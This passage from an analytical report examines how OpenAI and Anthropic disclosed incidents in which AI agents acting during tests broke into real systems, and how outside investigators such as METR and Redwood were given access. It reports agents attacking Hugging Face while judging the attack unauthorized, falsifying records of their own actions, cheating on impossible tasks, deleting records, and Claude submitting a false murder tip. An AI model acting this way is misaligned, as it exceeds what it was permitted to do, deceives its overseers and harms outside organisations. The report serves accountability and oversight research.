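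The 37-page report of 26 August covered the missed warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. The report also showed that the agents had seriously breached OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour the same day.

In Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer a question about them. Those instructions matter because the wording of a task can affect how far an agent goes to complete it. Forlini also complained that the report had no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat.

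OpenAI did quote several messages in its shorter post that day, along with some of the agents' reasoning. One agent thought attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but might serve the goal. These excerpts partly answer Schulman's question about how the agents justified themselves, but he had requested a transcript, and OpenAI chose what to quote.

It is hard to say how much the public pressure achieved. OpenAI had said in its first statement that it would share further details, so it might have published most of this anyway. But between 24 and 29 July it went from promising a report without saying when to promising one "in the coming weeks", and it kept that promise. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by the time the report came out. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

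### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much quicker response once the company began to look. Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, though it could not reach one of them at first, and told the public on 30 July.

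The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had taken about three months to notice them and six days to announce them. In a follow-up on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those run by other organisations. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

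Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, so Anthropic could have kept quiet with less risk of exposure than OpenAI. That makes Anthropic's disclosure better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's. Anthropic still had a selfish reason to speak, since people were likely to ask every large AI company whether its agents had done the same. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

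The July account turned out to be incomplete. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed the relevant records, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mostly blaming the test setup, in which Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet access. After a closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had behaved recklessly. It regretted making "such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

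Two other details were worse than they had seemed in July. Anthropic had found it reassuring then that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking, so stopping the first time may have been luck. The September report also said that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records at one organisation. In July, Anthropic had mentioned that the model reached a database there, but not the deletion.

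Anthropic blamed its early mistakes on its wish to disclose quickly, but it was slower to release some of the evidence. On 30 July, it promised to publish a lightly edited record of one incident within a week. It announced the release of that record on 9 September, which was nearly five weeks late unless it had already published a version in between.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

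In September, Anthropic promised to report regularly on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It covers less serious cases, such as Claude submitting forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

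Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement of the impact.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted an invented tip. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude left the name and contact fields blank and claimed to remember "someone matching the description in the area". The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the agency involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's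 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", a word TechRadar also used in the headline of *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. The tip had not harmed an investigation, but the police pointed out in their statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

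The police complaint covers both the delay in finding the tip and the delay in reporting it. The length of each depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip in early October, its monitoring was poor but it told the police promptly. If it found the tip during the huge search it described on 9 September, it took about a month to tell the police. That search was for serious break-ins, so it might well have missed a single web form.

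Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which was the main focus of *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training. It had already made isolation from the internet the default for cybersecurity tests in August, but that rule would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, which came from an ordinary web task. Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic, a drawback Anthropic accepted.

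| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told the public | Time to notice | Time to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | From 26 June | 5 July | 5 August | 9 days | 31 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | At least 85 days for the earliest | 6 days |
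| Claude breaks into further systems | January | August | 9 September | At least 6 months | 9 to 39 days |
| Claude sends a false murder tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Up to 81 days | At least 2 days |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic in this comparison, except on the takeover of its internal server, but mostly because Hugging Face noticed the attack, while Anthropic's victims had not raised an alarm. A company can also keep its time to tell short by not looking hard for incidents, because that time is measured only from when it finds one.

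### Whether releasing facts in stages helped

The best argument for releasing facts in stages is that other people can use them early. OpenAI's first statement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. If OpenAI had waited for its full report, the organisations that Claude had broken into might have gone another five weeks without knowing. OpenAI also dated each update to its statement, so readers could see what it had added. Hugging Face was less careful. Fortune noticed that it had quietly corrected its account to make clear that the agents had got into a customer's application hosted by another company, Modal Labs, and had not compromised Modal's infrastructure.

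Each company's first account made it look more in control than it had been, and outsiders learned the worst facts later, when fewer people were probably paying attention. A less generous reader might doubt that haste alone caused the errors, since some hasty errors should have made the companies look worse than they were. At least one error did, when OpenAI called its prototype a "pre-release" model. Some of the bias is also unavoidable, because a longer search can add incidents to a list but will rarely remove any.

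The most important question about an omission is whether the company already knew the fact. On 30 July, Anthropic did not know about the January incident, so its absence from the first report is weak evidence about the company's honesty. OpenAI knew on 21 July that agents had taken over one of its servers earlier that month, so staged disclosure is a weaker excuse for leaving that out.

Anthropic's mistaken explanation falls between these cases. The company offered a reassuring theory before it had done the work to support it, but it didn't hide evidence it had already understood. It could have responded just as quickly by publishing the dates, the number of incidents and what it had told the victims, and saying that it did not yet know why Claude had kept going. Instead, it used the theory to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's, and had to retract it six weeks later. The retraction was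 unusually frank and made Anthropic's later account more believable, but it also gave readers a reason to distrust the next quick explanation.

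## Investigations that the company commissions and limits

When people no longer believe a company's account of a failure, the company can ask someone else to investigate. OpenAI did this after its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and again after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Both times, OpenAI chose the investigators and had the final say on how much confidential material to make public.

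### The review of Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and new directors replaced most of the old ones. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that Altman and the old board had stopped trusting each other, that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board. The Information wrote that a review led by OpenAI's nonprofit board had exonerated him.

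OpenAI did not say in the summary what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the lawyers had found the accusation false, or true but too minor to justify dismissing him. That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the review had found that safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. Both statements could be true, since a board can dismiss someone for misleading it about safety without thinking the products unsafe.

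### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine

OpenAI was much more open in 2026. On 29 July, eight days after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it agreed to let three outsiders study the incident. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI picked them, but it is unlikely to have expected leniency from Greenblatt, who had just posted a list of 13 points he wanted explored.

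Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings and a long account of the conditions they had worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. OpenAI had agreed at the start that they could describe the investigation's general scope and terms. It first planned to give them two days on its premises and eventually allowed six, over three visits.

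OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for the public?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in an earlier METR proposal for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which gave it a chance to show that the test was partly to blame. The answer helped OpenAI and is also useful to anyone who runs such tests. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the method the agents were told to use, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

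The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. These questions probably matter more than the order of events in July to somebody deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own conduct, so the investigators were not to assess its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed came earlier. OpenAI described them in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.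 The investigators could therefore confirm what the agents had done, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's account of its employees' actions.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators read records of the model's actions and reasoning, but they could not run it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had shut the model down and blocked access to it.

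That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out reruns, so Wijk and colleagues had no way to learn whether the behaviour they read about was typical. Anthropic had learned only by rerunning its newest model that the model's restraint in one attack was not typical.

### Who read the transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if the transcripts had averaged one million tokens, a person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to finish them.

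Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They acknowledged that Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that they did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its first search for deception missed that agents had been falsifying records of their own actions. The investigators found this only on their third visit, in about 7% of the transcripts. They never caught Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

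The investigators had to use some AI model to finish in the time they had, but using this one is harder to defend if the concern is that AI systems will cooperate with each other against their human supervisors. A model from another company would have been less likely to share Sol's biases, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have let one read its confidential records.

### Money and redactions

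OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. This doesn't look like much of an inducement, because they used it to analyse OpenAI's own data.

The hope of being invited back is a stronger pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Disclosing this influence was honest, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

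OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, except the general description of scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published word for word, so the authors paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model had been trained and used. It commented on the writing too, and the authors changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

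In its notes on another evaluation for OpenAI, METR had been able to say that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. It still warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

The investigators' main protection was a statement at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers about the gap. If they had failed to agree over something important, the investigators could have said so in the statement. Readers can't see the missing material, but they learn whether the investigators think it matters.

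METR's favourable statement about OpenAI is more believable because its November 2026 notice about Anthropic's redactions was unfavourable. A favourable statement would be worthless if METR always gave one.

### What the extra visits changed

The investigation improved greatly after the first two days.

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full archive of agents' messages came late on the last day | Too much uncertainty for confident conclusions |
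| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and the full archive | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but with about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A bit over 90% of the relevant activity |

OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set that would show whether they were missing anything. They said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

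Four days later, the investigators warned in a draft submitted to OpenAI that their transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated their calculation, got about 30%, and invited them back to study a fuller set it had collected. Their right to describe the limits of their evidence seems to have helped them get this access, since OpenAI would otherwise have had to let them publish that they had seen less than a third of the activity.

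Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of what had happened and of the agents' goals "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If OpenAI had kept to its original two days, respected outsiders would have published a report based on a small and unrepresentative selection of the evidence.

To test the final set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, tried to trace each to an agent whose transcript they had, and succeeded with 99. If their transcripts had covered the senders of only 90% of the messages, they would have traced at least 99 about three times in 10,000. This is a good check, but it is weaker because Sol did the tracing and OpenAI supplied the message archive. The investigators noticed no sign that anyone had edited the transcripts, but they relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that no one had.

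### Whether it was independent

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They praised OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation and for letting them question nine of its researchers at a busy time. Other people in the safety community were glad to have an account besides the company's own.

Jackson and Ford also credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but were alarmed by how limited the invitation was. They wrote that the company that had built the escaped model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw" and would do so again next time. Cotra, who had worked on the investigation, partly agreed. She wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer data or bring in investigators.

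In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said OpenAI might have limited the audit, and cited new reporting and research suggesting that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. The harshest critics said the audit was not independent at all. A public agency investigates a plane crash whether or not the airline wants it to, but METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate and will need it again after the next incident. These critics mostly blamed OpenAI's terms and respected the work the three researchers did under them.

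Both sides are partly right, because the investigation was much more independent on some subjects than on others. The investigators reached conclusions about the agents' behaviour that OpenAI cannot have welcomed. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, their ethical doubts rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. If OpenAI had been using its redactions to protect its image, it would have removed findings like these first.

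In 2026, the public got a good deal of evidence about the software, but there was no independent investigation of how OpenAI and its managers had behaved. WilmerHale's earlier review did examine the conduct of the company's leaders, but the public got its conclusions without the evidence.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after the report came out, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

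*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said then that the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and made the letter public. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have made such a letter very risky for them.

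They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about how hard the model might be to monitor. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

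Each of them gave a different account of the reasons.

| Person | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. |
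| Balesni | He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies. |

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

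OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, whether any of it reached METR or which rules they broke. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about people they dismiss, and the three former employees have an interest in how their dismissals are described. But Korbak and Wang described the specific reasons they were given, while OpenAI responded only in general terms.

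The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Korbak told METR something OpenAI's rules did not allow him to share, OpenAI could truthfully say it dismissed him for mishandling information, and he could truthfully say it was for how he had talked to METR. The question would then be whether the rule was reasonable and whether he knew what it prohibited, since his job was to give outsiders confidential information. Wang's account does not involve METR, so the three cases may have had separate causes.

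In an earlier case, The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. It was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a planning document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. In both years, outsiders heard that safety researchers had broken confidentiality rules, but OpenAI did not let them see what the breach was. OpenAI may simply be strict with everyone because it has valuable secrets.

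### What the dismissals mean for the August report

The dismissals give little reason to doubt what Wijk and colleagues found. They came after publication, so they cannot have frightened staff during the interviews unless staff already expected trouble. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, not falsifying it. If Korbak did tell METR more than his managers wanted, that probably improved the August report.

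Korbak's claims affect how much weight readers should put on the investigators' praise. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had helped to work with "many forthcoming and collaborative researchers". Korbak says OpenAI dismissed the main technical contact over the way he did that work. If Korbak is right, the investigation went as well as it did partly because an employee took a risk that the company later punished, so its success is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own willingness to be open.

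The larger effect is on the next investigation. Employees who meet an outside assessor now know that a colleague who did so says he lost his job over it, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what the mistake was. Published rules would let employees speak freely up to a known limit, but with only a vague accusation to go on, cautious employees will say much less than they might be allowed to. If investigators then hear no complaints from staff, they will have learned less than they would have in July, just as silence from former employees is uninformative when a gag clause binds them. OpenAI could reduce this harm by stating what staff may tell an assessor, which would not require publishing personal details.

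### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included giving a company time to fix what assessors found before they published it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

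OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the programme on 16 November. It named four organisations and included rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces terms for the other two.

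| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
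| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

This programme is better than the August terms in several ways. Apollo alone has more people and far more time than the whole Hugging Face investigation had. Apollo and METR will study how training shapes a model's behaviour, and Apollo will look for misbehaviour in ordinary internal use. OpenAI had kept both subjects out of the earlier inquiry. OpenAI has also kept working with METR, although the three researchers had feared it would use the dismissals to end that work.

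Apollo's publication rules are also more precise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which lets readers know that a claim was left out.

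The assessors still have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought talking to staff mattered because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

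Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz was happy the programme existed and thought the four organisations credible, but he agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which at least suggests that the firm values its independence.

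If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI may want this rule to keep track of its secrets, but it also means that an employee who has seen something worrying can't discuss it privately with an assessor without the company knowing first. The dismissals make the rule matter more, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI had dismissed the man who used to talk to METR.

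## How lost trust shows and how it has been measured

METR joined OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments about six weeks after news of the dismissals broke. This is weak evidence of trust, because METR has no other way to study OpenAI's internal models. The terms an evaluator insists on are better evidence. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It then published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator that trusted Anthropic would have had less need for this right, though METR may also have wanted it for its readers.

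If trust means being willing to rely on a company's word when you can't check it, the best evidence comes from people who had a real choice about relying on it and something to lose. The table grades the main kinds of evidence by that standard.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated poll about named companies | How many people believe each company, and whether that changes | Nobody appears to have run one | Potentially the strongest |
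| A resignation with a stated reason | Why one well-informed person stopped relying on a company | Many people resign over the danger of AI itself | Strong for that person, weak for the community |
| A job board's decision to list a company | Whether an organisation will send people there | It may list jobs at a company it distrusts | Moderate |
| Forum posts and votes | What the most engaged readers think | People without a complaint rarely post | Weak |
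| Continued cooperation | That working with the company seems worthwhile | There may be no alternative | Weak |
| A score for disclosure | How much a company publishes | A company can publish a lot and still mislead | Very weak |

### What polls have asked

Nobody appears to have published a poll asking safety researchers, company staff or forum users how much they trust particular AI companies, let alone repeated one. Existing surveys had other aims. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. The survey covered their demographics, personalities and views on alignment (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

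The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* came a little closer to measuring trust. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the safety community had made. Some said the community had encouraged a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, and three said it was too close to those companies. The other 14 may have shared this concern, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone. The interviews ended before OpenAI's exit agreements became public, so they cannot show how people reacted to them.

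The public polls available for comparison measure whether people trust AI companies with power more than whether they think the companies are honest. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed. Someone could believe everything in Anthropic's system cards and still want elected governments to make those decisions. A Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts also found a concern that is more about power than honesty. The experts named regulatory capture as one of their top concerns, fearing that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

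A better poll would describe a specific claim, such as a company's statement that its new model had passed a safety test, and ask whether people would believe it without outside confirmation. It would name each company and ask about its leaders and staff separately. In one forum discussion, a commenter objected that Anthropic was not the kind of thing one could trust or distrust, and another replied that the criticism was clearly aimed at its leaders.

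The poll would also have to follow the same people over time. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a survey of the effective altruism community, which overlaps with the safety community, asked members how they had responded. One reader of the results pointed out that anyone who had left because of FTX would probably not have answered.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in the community lose trust in a company, and half of them leave the community. A survey of the remaining 900 would find that 11% distrust the company, although 20% of the original group do. If the other 100 then leave too, the next survey would find no distrust, and trust would seem to have recovered although nobody had changed their mind.

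### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon was mainly alarmed about AI and the race to build it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would force it to cut corners (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).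 He would still have had these reasons to leave if Anthropic had been completely truthful.

The headline on Mills's article called Coxon a whistleblower, but he revealed nothing in the interview that Anthropic had hidden. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests, and Coxon gave his up by leaving after four. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers was in 2024. Coxon's loss of equity also answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a way to raise a company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so he probably didn't write his posts to help Anthropic's rival.

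Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he believed it was "trying its best". Coxon left and Hubinger stayed even though they agreed about the danger, so the number of frightened employees would be a poor measure of distrust.

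The staff statement on slowing AI progress, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has the same limitation as a measure of distrust. A copy of the signature list from 28 July includes 1,134 people, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so an employee's signature does not necessarily express distrust of the company's leaders.

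Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid journalists or strangers online. A much larger share of the current employees who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. That letter accused the companies of silencing their staff, so signing it openly was riskier.

### Departures over honesty and openness

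Where people go after resigning gives some clue to what they had lost faith in. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, but Jan Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024 in protest at its priorities (Fortune, 2025). He was still willing to help a company build advanced AI, so his objection was evidently to OpenAI itself. He had also led the team that never received its promised computing power, which gave him a specific reason to doubt the company's word.

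Researchers also change companies for pay, colleagues and interesting work, and they move in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. VKTR reported that Dylan Scandinaro, formerly a safety researcher at Anthropic, had joined OpenAI. Either company could look like the one losing trust, depending on whether one counted only Leike's move or only Scandinaro's.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because of difficulty publishing his research. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer do his most important work effectively. This matters to outsiders because researchers' papers are one of the few sources of information about a company that its communications staff do not write. But Carlini kept the details private, so readers cannot tell which research Google had held up or whether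 it had good reasons.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, came closer to questioning the company's integrity when he resigned in early 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, integrity includes matching words with actions. However, Sharma was writing about himself as well as the organisation, and about a series of global crises. VKTR's account of his letter includes no specific promise that Anthropic had broken, so the letter is weak evidence about the company's honesty.

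Two other researchers, Joe Benton from Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, moved to independent work around the time Coxon resigned, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton was about to join METR.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said his concern was "not about one particular company". He defended his former colleagues' sincerity, writing that Hubinger, once his manager, truly believed the figure of more than 10%. But he thought companies could lose control of their systems without the public knowing. He called for more disclosure about the pace of AI progress, stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies met adequate safety standards.

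Benton seems to trust many people at Anthropic but think the public should not have to trust them. His departure is therefore good evidence that what companies publish is not enough, though it does little to show that Anthropic lied. He had worked on Anthropic's safety team and could compare what it knew with what outsiders could see. He also had other options, unlike an evaluator that must accept a company's terms or go without access.

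The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did not choose to leave, so their cases are better evidence of how far the company trusted its staff than of their trust in it.

### Whether to advertise jobs at OpenAI

Many newcomers to the field use the job board run by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. In July 2024, six weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, Raemon accused the company of "manipulativeness, recklessness, and failure to prioritize meaningful existential safety work" in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). Raemon thought some people should perhaps still work at OpenAI, but that effective altruism organisations should not give it free recruitment help. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, although he found that case less clear.

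The manager of the job board largely agreed about OpenAI. He wrote that the company had been significantly manipulative and that he had lost confidence that it would prioritize preventing existential catastrophes. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the charity had limited the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. But he did not want to remove them all. He argued that the board was not meant to endorse employers and that a good person in one of these jobs might still reduce the danger.

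Critics replied that job-seekers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intended. One person who recruits people into AI safety considered no longer sending them to the charity unless it added warning labels. Raemon argued that the safety jobs at OpenAI suited only people with more skill and background knowledge than a public job board could select for. He also wanted the charity to say what would make it reject a "safety" job as fake.

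This exchange is some of the clearest evidence that trust in a particular company fell. The job board's manager said openly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and the charity narrowed what it advertised. The board still carried some of OpenAI's jobs, however, so continued cooperation is a poor guide to trust.

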